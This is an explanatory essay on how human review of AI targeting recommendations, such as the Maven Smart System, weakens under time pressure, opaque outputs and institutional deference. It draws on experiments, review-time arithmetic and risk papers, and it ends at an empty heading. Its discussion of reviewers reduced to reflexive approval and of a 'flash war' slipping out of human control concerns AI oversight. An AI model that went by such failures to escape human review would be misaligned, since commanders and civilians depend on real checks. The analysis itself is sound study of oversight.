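# How human review of AI-assisted military decisions weakens under time pressure, opacity and institutional deference

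## What a human reviewer is meant to do in an AI-assisted military decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data for targets, assess threats and rank possible courses of action. They usually promise that a person will approve the result before anyone acts on it. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, he praised AI tools that turn hours or days of work into seconds (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). But at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

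The reviewer is whoever must accept or refuse the machine's recommendation, whether a junior analyst or a general. Review is nominal when that person formally approves each recommendation but could not realistically have caught an error. Nominal and careful review can look the same to an outsider, since both can end in a recorded approval.

### One recommendation, from sensor to strike

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images in a command post at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. An AI program had just scanned the same images for targets and marked a decommissioned tank for the soldiers to confirm. They decided the program was right, and the system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a wheeled rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) gives this account, relaying a Bloomberg report.

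The same corps developed the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform, through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this work. American headquarters around the world now use Maven, and in wartime a recommendation in the system goes through more steps than the one about the tank at Fort Liberty did.

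Data on one target can come from drone video, ground-based radar, intercepted signals and synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from a moving platform, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says more than 179 data feeds go into Maven, according to GZERO Media (2026). Software then does the initial analysis, counting vehicles or people and flagging objects of interest. An analyst reviews the labels, a step that CSIS says Maven makes "quick and straightforward".

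After a label is confirmed, somebody still has to match a weapon to the target and get a commander's permission to fire. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes CSET's description of these stages without Maven, when they are done by hand with many chances for error. The commander has more to judge than the analyst does. Even if the object is a tank, the commander must ask whether it is still there, whether the law permits an attack on it, who is nearby and whether destroying it is worth the harm. The commander can approve the strike, refuse it or ask for more surveillance, and the order goes to a launcher or an aircraft only if the commander approves.

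A chain like this often has more than one reviewer, such as an analyst and a commander, and each may rely on the other to catch mistakes. Reviewers can also check only what the software has flagged. They can remove a wrongly labelled lorry from the list, but cannot add a hospital that never appeared on the map. For this reason, Bode (2025) objects in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that focusing on the last step draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

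### Who holds the decision

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Maven is the best-known military example. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) divides the tasks that vendors and governments propose for such systems into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. The systems range from a tool that works out from an image which ground a sniper could see to products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In early demonstrations of these products, a single assistant analysed intelligence, drafted courses of action and sent commands straight to an uncrewed vehicle. Whether such an assistant only advises or also acts depends on how the user has set it up.

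The "loop" vocabulary describes where a person stands in relation to the action. With a human in the loop, the action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. At Fort Liberty, for example, no message went to the launcher until the soldiers had confirmed the tank.

With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. Bode describes weapons that detect and fire on targets unless the operator vetoes the attack within a limited time. An example that doesn't involve firing weapons is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an American aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude, and pilots keep their hands off the stick because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the pilots' manual requires them to stay "out of the loop" and yet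 to monitor the launch closely. Despite that wording, the pilots are on the loop in the usual sense, because they monitor a system that is already acting.

An autonomous weapon identifies, tracks and attacks targets without further human intervention. Reports from Ukraine cited by Bode describe loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area before diving onto a target) that attack without human approval in the final stage of flight. Operators usually do approve attacks by loitering munitions, so the same type of weapon may or may not count as autonomous.

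None of these labels shows whether the person has any real influence. Critics of the loop vocabulary therefore call for meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires people to be able to understand and direct a use of force, not just be present for it. The debate first focused on the moment of firing, but later versions extend control across a system's whole life, from research and testing to retirement. A person added only at the end risks being "ornamental", a word Bode takes from earlier critics.

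Others doubt that control is the right word. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) starts from the tension between using the machine's speed and keeping human control within the decision cycle, and proposes a relationship of command instead. US policy refers to appropriate levels of human judgement. Kahn defends that wording and points out that militaries have never made human control of every tool their standard practice. Kahn's example of the carrier pilot is a fair warning against assuming that more human intervention always means fewer accidents, but it applies poorly to targeting. A catapult launch is the same narrow task each time, and everyone on deck can see at once whether it worked, whereas a strike on a misidentified building may look like a success for weeks.

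### Two opposite errors

Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its reliability and the other evidence justify. Kahn stresses that reviewers can follow the advice even after seeing evidence that contradicts it. According to psychological research that Bode cites, this tendency grows under high pressure and stress, which are common in war. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice more than its reliability and the other evidence justify. Experiments on military personnel have found both errors.

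Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and refusing it when it is likely to be wrong. This is hard to recognise from outside. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything lets all 10 through. A reviewer who distrusts the system and refuses 50 at random stops about 5 of the bad ones but also rejects about 45 good ones. A reviewer who refuses exactly 10 looks perfectly calibrated and may be, but if those refusals are random, they catch only one error on average.

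A refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of the quality of review on its own. Assessors also need to know which recommendations were wrong, and in war they learn this late or never. Refusal isn't a safe default either, because a reviewer who doubts a warning of an incoming missile may get people on their own side killed.

### What review needs if it is to catch errors

To stop a wrong recommendation, a reviewer needs enough time, independent grounds for judging the output, and the practical power to refuse it. Hours of study are of little use if the reviewer has only an unexplained label to examine, and a second source of evidence does not help if nobody has time to read it. Even a reviewer who has both, and correctly concludes that the machine is wrong, cannot stop the recommendation without the practical power to refuse it.

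Tempo, the pace at which recommendations arrive and superiors expect decisions, reduces the time available for review. Army Times quotes CSET's report as saying that the ultimate goal for Maven is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. The 18th Airborne Corps had by then shown that a team of 20 could do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions evenly and did nothing else, each would face 50 an hour and have 72 seconds for each one. The hourly figure is a goal, and many tactical decisions involve no strike. Seventy-two seconds may be plenty for a tank in an open field, but it is very little for deciding whether the people in a house are fighters or a family, which can take days of watching.

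Opacity, the reviewer's inability to find out why the system produced its output, weakens the grounds for judgement but does not always remove them. The soldiers at Fort Liberty did not need the program's reasons, because they had the satellite image and knew what a tank looks like. Their evidence came from the same image the program used, but it did not depend on the program's conclusion. When software combines dozens of feeds into a score, or predicts where an enemy unit will move next, the reviewer has no single image to look at and, without the system's reasons, may have nothing to check.

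Faults in the system can be just as hard to see. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that spots flooded buildings from the air. If it were trained on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work on Russian or German landscapes. Operators notice such a decline easily in some cases but not in others. A reviewer who does not know where the training images came from has no particular reason to be suspicious.

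Institutional deference is a reviewer's tendency to go along with a system's output because the organisation, its procedures or superiors stand behind it. It weakens the reviewer's power to refuse, and can do so without changing their formal authority. For example, a lieutenant on a night shift might be able to approve a recommendation with one click, but have to write a justification and phone a colonel to refuse it. If the colonel has already told the launcher crew to stand ready, the lieutenant may approve the recommendation despite doubting it.

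The lieutenant may not trust the machine at all, even though the lieutenant's approval would look in the log like automation bias, which is misplaced trust in the machine. The difference matters for any remedy, because teaching such an officer how image classifiers fail would only strengthen a doubt that the officer already had and did not act on. A remedy would have to reduce the consequences the officer faces for refusing.

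Meeting all these conditions does not guarantee good review, because people tire and lose attention over long stretches of monitoring. Bode quotes legal scholars who complain that rules requiring a human in the loop typically fail to account for that human's "needs, skills, or frailties". But a reviewer who lacks time, grounds or the power to refuse will fail even when rested and well trained.

### Four works and the evidence they offer

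Four works bear on the argument that human review weakens in this way, and they offer very different kinds of support.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states should handle advanced AI, warns in a short passage on command and control that the role of the human in the loop may shrink to reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept". This is a forecast by well-placed observers, who report no data on reviewers. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which markets a decision-support chatbot called Donovan to government users.

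Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* is a philosophical argument built on imagined civilian cases: a hiring manager, a doctor and a student choosing a career. It is relevant to review because it contrasts algorithms with books. A reader can weigh a book's argument, but the user of a deep learning system, which extracts patterns from more data than a person could sort through, has no comparable way to check its conclusion. The cases concern people whose decisions drift away from their own values, which is a different failure from striking the wrong target. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) also addresses civilian decisions, those of judges. Geddes argues that as predictive algorithms guide more of these decisions, they change how legal institutions understand the people before them, with long-term consequences for the institutions' legitimacy.

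*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the only experiment among the four, compared the choices of 214 national security experts, who played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in 48 teams, with those of teams simulated by language models. The experts and the models played separately, so the experiment can show how their choices differ, but no expert had a model's recommendation to accept or refuse.

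None of the four directly measures how well a military reviewer catches errors under time pressure, opacity and institutional deference together. To measure this, researchers would have to give serving officers a system's recommendations with known errors planted among them, and count how many errors the officers stop. They would also have to vary how much time the officers have, how much access they have to the system's reasons, and the consequences of refusing a recommendation.

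## Tempo: how volume and rivalry shorten the time for review

Reviewers can run out of time because software produces recommendations faster than they can check them, or because an opponent moves so fast that waiting for a proper check is dangerous. The two problems often occur together in war. A headquarters with too many recommendations can, at least in principle, bring in more reviewers, but that would not help a crew that has 90 seconds to decide about an incoming missile.

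Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to GZERO Media. These figures measure the system's capacity and don't show how many targets anyone reviewed, or for how long. Manson, also in GZERO Media, warns that the work behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

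In the war in Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. In Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson points out that AI does not necessarily explain the total. Planners can also prepare targets for the first day of a war long in advance, so the strikes may not have required 1,000 reviews that day.

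### How much time each recommendation gets

The average time for a review is the staff's total reviewing time divided by the number of recommendations. Suppose that R reviewers each work H hours, that they spend a share u of those hours on review, and that N recommendations arrive in the same period. The average in seconds is then

t = (R × H × 3600 × u) / N

The 3,600 turns hours into seconds. The share u is always below 1, because reviewers also attend briefings, answer messages, write reports and eat.

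In a hypothetical headquarters, 10 reviewers work 12 hours a day and spend half of that time on review. Together they have 216,000 seconds of reviewing time a day.

| Recommendations a day | Average time for each | Reviewers needed to keep 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 minutes | 10 |
| 3,000 | 72 seconds | 100 |
| 10,000 | about 22 seconds | 334 |

A reviewer with 12 minutes can look at earlier footage of a building and ask a colleague about it, but one with 22 seconds can only look at the picture and click. To keep 12 minutes per review when recommendations rise from 300 to 3,000, the headquarters needs 100 reviewers instead of 10. A software update can multiply the recommendations overnight, but finding and training 90 more reviewers takes much longer.

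More recommendations also mean more errors to catch. If 2% are wrong, 300 recommendations contain 6 errors and 10,000 contain 200, so the reviewers have to find many more errors while spending far less time on each case.

The average overstates the time available for each review. If an analyst and a commander must both check every recommendation and are drawn from the same pool of 10, each has 6 minutes instead of 12. Recommendations also arrive in bursts. If 1,000 of the 3,000 arrive within a single hour, the staff have 18,000 seconds of reviewing time, or 18 seconds for each recommendation, unless they let a queue build up. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, they would face that pace every hour, although CSET makes clear that the goal includes decisions to dismiss a target.

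This arithmetic doesn't show how much time is enough to review a given target, and actual review times are hard to establish. Early reports said some reviews in Gaza took only seconds, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes those reports as likely to be wrong.

### How many systems one operator can supervise

Robotics researchers have a related way to estimate an operator's limits. They call the number of robots that one person can run at once the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on robot swarms, gives a formula from Olsen and Goodrich:

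fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If a robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can in theory manage ten robots.

Estimates from quite different tasks are close to that number. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work estimating that one operator can handle 8 to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes tests by Olsen and Wood in which people directed simulated robots in a search task, and the gains from adding robots shrank after about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that the limit depends heavily on the task.

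*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, reports more recent timings. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Operators took about 5 seconds to check a drone that was taking off after charging, 38 seconds to steer one by hand and 51 seconds to plan a new route. At these timings, one operator could supervise roughly nine to twelve drones, depending on the mix of steering and planning.

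Fan-out measures how many machines an operator can keep running acceptably, and an operator could do that while missing most of the machines' errors. A fan-out of ten therefore does not show that one person can review the output of ten targeting systems.

Like the review-time formula, fan-out relies on averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses laboratory trials with single robots to estimate that ten of them would keep one operator busy for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It proposes queueing the alerts and pausing only the robot that needs help. An air-defence crew can't do the same, because a second missile keeps approaching while the crew deals with the first.

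Designers can raise fan-out by building machines that need attention less often, or by making each interaction shorter. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* recommends sending one command to many robots, which spreads the operator's time across all of them. This makes sense for moving a swarm across a field, but in target review the equivalent is approving a whole batch with one click, possibly without examining any of the targets.

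### Why a rival's speed adds pressure

Adding reviewers can't extend a deadline that the enemy sets. If a mobile launcher will drive away in five minutes, and it takes four minutes to collect the data, choose a weapon and reach the commander, one minute is left for review, whether the headquarters has 10 reviewers or 100.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. They suggest that the need to keep up could lead officers to delegate decisions to software even when they know it makes errors. They offer this as one reason to expect automation bias among officers, not as a finding.

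Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, explain how time pressure could reinforce itself. Sensors give commanders more information than they can absorb. AI helps them interpret it, so an army that uses AI can act sooner, and its rivals need AI to keep pace. As more armies adopt it, combat speeds up further and people find it harder to make well-informed decisions in time, which strengthens the case for delegating more decisions to machines. The researchers think humans may eventually be unable to follow the battlefield and have to hand over control.

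According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, rivalry can reduce human control even if nobody wants that. The paper treats this as a collective action problem, in which each side acts reasonably given what the other is doing and both end up worse off. In one of its examples, leaders believe that more autonomous weapons carry a 10% chance of losing control of the AI and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing the war, so they may well accept the 10% risk. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a general who values careful review might still agree to shorten it.

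The paper then argues that if several states let computers retaliate without human approval, a false alarm could turn into a war before people can step in. The three researchers call this a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. They cite Stanislav Petrov as an example of what a person can contribute. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be false, although protocol required him to treat it as real.

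The argument is strongest where seconds decide the outcome, as in missile defence or some cyberattacks. It is much weaker for a strike on a bridge, which can wait a day. It also depends on the assumption that the faster side gains an advantage, but an army that quickly attacks the wrong targets wastes its missiles and may kill its own soldiers. Whether or not speed wins wars, commanders will feel pressure to act faster if they believe it does and think their rival is getting faster.

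Hendrycks returned to the subject two years later with Schmidt and Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The warning about reviewers who keep clicking "accept" comes from a section on military strength that argues for putting more AI into the armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues open it with the history of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany adopted more systematically in the Second. They argue that a state can invent something first and still fall behind if it doesn't use the invention. They then recommend securing the supply of drones and bringing AI into command and control and cyber offence.

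Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI can sift battlefield data faster than human officers, which tempts commanders to rely on its judgements. They say that using it in command and control and in cyber offence would greatly improve military capabilities. But they warn that the same dynamic "risks reducing" the human in the loop to a reflexive click, as events move too fast for meaningful oversight. They mention this risk only briefly and don't estimate how much time meaningful review needs.

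The paper's executive summary calls carefully integrating AI into command and control "increasingly essential" for military strength, so citing the passage as a case against military AI is a misreading. Elsewhere, Hendrycks and colleagues call maintaining meaningful human control over such systems a "wicked problem", an open-ended one that no purely technical fix will solve.

They propose selective review, arguing that human approval of every lower-level engagement may matter less than explicit human approval of severe or escalatory attacks. Under the review-time formula, if only 300 of 10,000 recommendations need a full review, the 10 hypothetical reviewers again have 12 minutes for each one.

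But somebody has to decide in advance which attacks count as severe, and the flash war that Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent begins with "a minor AI mistake". Such a mistake could easily occur in a lower-level engagement that nobody has to approve. A human would then review only the next decision, when the other side may already be responding. The definition of severity also matters, because a strike on the wrong house may kill a family without escalating the war.

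### What deadlines do to reliance on AI advice

Neither paper tests whether people rely more on a machine when they are short of time, but psychologists and computer scientists have tested this in the laboratory. In most of the recent experiments, people under time pressure relied more on the machine's advice, usually by a modest amount, but they did not always accept more incorrect advice.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answer in 17.7% of trials when they had 2 seconds to look and in 14.8% when they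 had 10. The effect is small (d = 0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation). Some of the extra changes were sensible, because people who had less time to look made more mistakes for the system to correct.

When the system was wrong, its advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its starting level with 2 seconds of viewing and by 31% with 10 seconds. The difference between the two viewing times was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also overruled the system when it was right. Even with its help, they scored between 78% and 80%, well below what it would have scored alone.

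Experts also rely more on AI advice under a deadline. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years of experience, estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. Half the images had a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a difference of just under half a standard deviation.

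Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts correctly judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of the total, then switched to the wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The countdown may have made the errors larger, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure.

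Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found the largest increase in accepted errors, in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They gave 316 people logic puzzles about sick aliens who needed medicine, and put timers on the screen for some of them. When the AI's recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, the rate of overreliance (agreement with wrong recommendations) was 0.41 without timers and 0.59 with them. Among other participants, who had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, the rate rose only from 0.36 to 0.44.

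The AI still helped people who were in a hurry. Timers cut accuracy from 66% to 51% without the AI, but only from 77% to 74% when its recommendation was shown first. A commander could fairly argue from these numbers that, if time is short anyway, a reviewer does better with a fallible machine than without one.

In a smaller experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked with a timer kept behaving much the same way after it was switched off. If military reviewers are like them, a quieter period after a busy one won't by itself restore careful habits.

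In some studies, however, people relied on AI less when they had less time. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people first formed their own view, then usually relied on the AI less if they had little time to reconsider. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency clinicians, also cites evidence that people accept AI recommendations more often when they have longer to decide.

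Whether people form their own judgement before or after seeing the machine's recommendation probably explains much of the disagreement. Changing one's mind takes time, so a short deadline tends to leave people with whatever view they started from, whether their own or the machine's. An analyst who uses Maven sees a box that the software has already drawn around a possible target, so the analyst's task is closer to the puzzles where the recommendation came first.

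Whether more compliance does harm depends on how good the advice is. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* recounts a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller with a highly reliable aid. People with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it did alone. Under time pressure, they complied and matched or beat it. More compliance therefore helps when a system is very reliable, but that is also a reason to remove the human reviewer.

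*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance as established enough to test a new measure of reliance against it. Programmers get either one hour or four for a task, and a valid measure should be higher for those with one hour. Given Cao's results, the assumption that time pressure increases reliance is a little too strong, at least for people who form a judgment before they see the advice.

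Two experiments used tasks closer to military work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions, as a strike planner would, and increased the time pressure towards the end. Under pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, asked people to accept or reject a machine's advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. More information from the system, which also takes time to read, improved their decisions but did not cancel the effect of the shorter deadline.

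All these experiments imposed time pressure from outside, with timers, disappearing images or tighter schedules. Rosbach and colleagues note that in a clinic the pressure usually comes from the number of cases, and the same is true of a headquarters with 3,000 recommendations to get through. A reviewer there may have no countdown on any single case and could spend ten minutes on one, but the queue would grow. An experiment with a countdown can't show whether people slow down for the right cases under those conditions.

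### Whether automation frees time for the hard cases

Defenders of these systems reasonably reply to the arithmetic that analysts used to spend much of their day on work that needed no judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the programme behind the system, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, they can spend far more of the day on analysis. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement.

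In the formula, this is a rise in u. If the 10 hypothetical reviewers could spend only 3% of their time on review, they could review 18 recommendations a day at 12 minutes each. If software raised that share to half, they could review 300 at the same pace. The number of recommendations could therefore grow almost seventeenfold before reviewers had less time for each one.

This gain is limited, however, because raising the share of staff time spent on review from 3% to 100% would multiply review time by only about 33. CSIS reports a tenfold increase in targeting speed from computer vision, and an intelligence official's estimate of a further fivefold increase from language models. If the two multiply, the same staff could face 50 times as many targets. Even if they did nothing but review, they would have about a third less time for each target than before.

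These numbers are rough because Cukor gave them from memory. The number of staff may also change. CSIS estimates that Maven now has about 80,000 users, up from 20,000 in May 2025, and some of them are presumably reviewers. But an armed force can use the saved time to cut staff. The 18th Airborne Corps' team of 20 drew praise for its small size rather than for giving each person more time to think.

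A more careful version of the reply is that the average will fall but is the wrong measure, because reviewers can deal with routine cases quickly and save their time for the hard ones. If 2,700 of the 3,000 daily recommendations are routine and take 30 seconds each, they use 81,000 of the 216,000 seconds available. That leaves seven and a half minutes for each of the other 300, instead of 72 seconds.

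The same plan fails at 10,000 recommendations. If 9,000 are routine, checking each for 30 seconds takes 270,000 seconds, more than the staff have in total, and leaves no time for the 1,000 hard cases. The reviewers would have to cut each routine check to a few seconds or let the software approve those cases by itself.

The plan also requires a person or program to separate routine cases from hard ones before anyone has looked at them properly. A hard case sorted as routine gets 30 seconds from a reviewer who has no reason to expect a problem. Misidentified civilians are especially likely to be sorted this way if the software labels them as fighters with high confidence. The remaining hard cases need more time than the old average, because that average included the easy ones.

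Automation frees time for hard cases when the volume of cases grows more slowly than the time saved, the sorting is reliable, and commanders let reviewers keep the saved time instead of asking for more targets. Public evidence on whether this has happened is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. That counts against any promise that faster processing automatically leads to more careful strikes. But harm can rise for many reasons, such as a more intense campaign, and casualty counts don't measure how long analysts spent on each target.

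## Opacity: approving a recommendation without its reasons

Extra time helps a reviewer only if there is something to check. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* imagines software that advises a commander to send a main battle tank into a town. Armies normally send infantry, because tanks in built-up areas are easy targets for soldiers on foot. The advice may be a blunder, or it may be very good if the town holds almost no enemy infantry and only a tank is fast and powerful enough to drive the enemy from positions they are still preparing on the far side.

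If the software shows only the recommended move, the commander doesn't know which assumption to test and has to accept or refuse the whole plan. A commander who knew that the plan depended on empty streets, for example, could send a drone to check.

### Why the reasons may be unavailable

Sometimes the screen doesn't show the reasons for a recommendation. Many algorithms give no information about how they reached a recommendation, as Karlan points out, though the organisation behind the system may know more. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which an institution could find out the reasons but doesn't pass them on, such as when a bank tells a customer only that the system has decided. A headquarters could solve this problem by redesigning the display.

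Complexity is harder to deal with. A deep neural network can have billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and even its engineers often can't tell how it produced a particular output. Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that tracing the calculation wouldn't necessarily help, because its steps are too unlike human thinking for a person to understand.

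In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish systems that nobody can understand from systems that people could understand but in practice don't. In the second case, users may lack the training, or developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months, before anyone has finished examining the previous version.

Companies also keep their methods secret to protect their intellectual property, which can make even a simple algorithm opaque to its users. Armed forces face this problem when they buy commercial products. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency and military AI, lists off-the-shelf technology among the obstacles to commanders' understanding of AI systems in conflicts such as those in Ukraine and Gaza.

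Military classification also creates opacity. In *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, Jenna Burrell groups state secrecy with corporate secrecy. Sullivan expects details of military targeting systems to remain classified at the highest level and considers this appropriate. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for opaque software inside a secretive national security system.

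Deeks worries mainly about Congress, the courts and the public, who have to oversee decisions they can't see. A commander with the right clearance may see much that Congress can't. Classification could still hide evidence from a reviewer, for example if their clearance doesn't cover the informant or the intercepted call behind a target nomination.

A single recommendation can be opaque for all of these reasons, and removing one leaves the others. Even if a company published all its code, the network would be too complex to follow.

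### How an opaque aid can lead people to act against their values

Karlan examines how opacity affects the person who decides. The argument starts from the philosopher David Brink's account of authenticity, in which people decide authentically when they act on ideals they reflectively and sincerely accept at the time. Someone who believes that corporate lawyers mostly serve the rich, but becomes one for the money, makes an inauthentic choice. The choice is still free, because nobody forced it.

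A decision aid can embody values its user doesn't share. In an invented example, a hiring manager named Hallie has over 250 applications for one job and wants to find a qualified person fairly. Software cuts the pile to 15, and she interviews six people and hires one who does well. But the software may have rejected equally qualified applicants because it associated some feature of their CVs with poor performance. If so, Hallie's search was unfair even though she cares about fairness.

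She also has no way to find this out. In a second version of the story, Hallie has doubts and tries to query the software, but it has no query function. The vendor tells her the software's workings are a business secret. She is short of time and uses it anyway.

In a third version, a human assistant screens the applicants first. Hallie notices that the chosen applicants have white-sounding names and degrees from elite private colleges, and asks why. The assistant says they want the "right kind of people". Hallie is appalled and refuses to use the list. The assistant may be as biased as the software, but Hallie can ask the assistant why and act on the answer. Karlan concludes that people who rely on opaque algorithms risk acting against their own values without knowing it.

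The contrast is a little too favourable to the assistant, who admits the prejudice as soon as Hallie asks. A more careful assistant would have given a respectable reason. Hallie also spots the pattern in the chosen CVs before she asks anything, and she could have checked the software's 15 in the same way. People can still examine an opaque system's results, though opacity makes a suspicious pattern harder to explain.

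Karlan gives four conditions that together make an inauthentic decision likely:

- The problem is complex, so the person needs help with it.
- The algorithm gives a moderate degree of aid, which means that it matters a good deal but the decision is still up to the person.
- The algorithm is relatively opaque.
- The user knows little about algorithms of this kind.

The last condition doesn't require Hallie to understand the code. If she had known that audits had found some CV filters unfair, she could have treated the list with more caution. Karlan calls the framework informal, and it has no thresholds for complexity or opacity.

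### An officer who wants to spare civilians

Karlan's cases are all civilian, so applying the argument to war extends it. In a hypothetical military case, an officer is committed to sparing civilians, even where the law would permit a strike. Software flags a house as an enemy command post. Its developers trained it on past strikes that commanders had rated as successes, and the ratings recorded whether the target was destroyed but not who else died. The software therefore gives no weight to the neighbours, and nothing on the screen shows this.

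An officer who asks why an AI system recommended striking a particular house may be told by the manufacturer that the model is proprietary and by the programme office that the training data are classified. The officer may then approve the strike without knowing the reasons for the recommendation. If a sergeant had nominated the house, the officer could have asked who lived next door and found out if nobody had checked.

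All four conditions hold in this case. Judging whether the house is a military target and what harm an attack would do is complex. The software has narrowed thousands of buildings down to one, but the officer still decides. The nomination comes without reasons, and the officer knows little about how developers train such models.

Other evidence can help the officer avoid some of these mistakes, as the soldiers at Fort Liberty could check the satellite image themselves. In an example from Wood and Rebera, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but someone watching the video sees no weapon.

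Video helps less when the system has made no factual mistake. Wood and Rebera mention the "naked soldier" cases from the philosophy of war, in which an enemy soldier is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The soldier is a legitimate target, so a system that works perfectly would flag him, but some officers would refuse to fire. If one of those officers sees only a symbol on a map, they approve a strike they would have rejected after seeing the man. This may be the closest military match to Hallie's situation, because the system has worked correctly and the officer has still acted against a sincere commitment.

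But authenticity can't be the main standard for judging a strike. In one of Karlan's medical cases, software wrongly predicts that an unconscious patient would want aggressive treatment. The doctor, who is committed to respecting patients' wishes, has no other way to learn them and gives the treatment. Karlan holds that the decision was inauthentic even if the doctor was blameless, but accepts that this is probably not the most worrying thing about it. The officer's compromised values likewise matter far less than the deaths next door.

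If a blameless mistake can make a decision inauthentic, then so could a misprinted map. The problem can arise without opacity, although opacity makes the mistake harder to notice. A decision can also be authentic and terrible. In the fourth version of Hallie's story, she doesn't care about fairness and happily accepts the assistant's prejudice. Karlan sees nothing valuable in that match between her values and her methods. Similarly, an officer who doesn't care about civilians and uses software that gives no weight to harming them would be acting authentically, but the law of war would still apply.

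### Why full automation falls outside the argument

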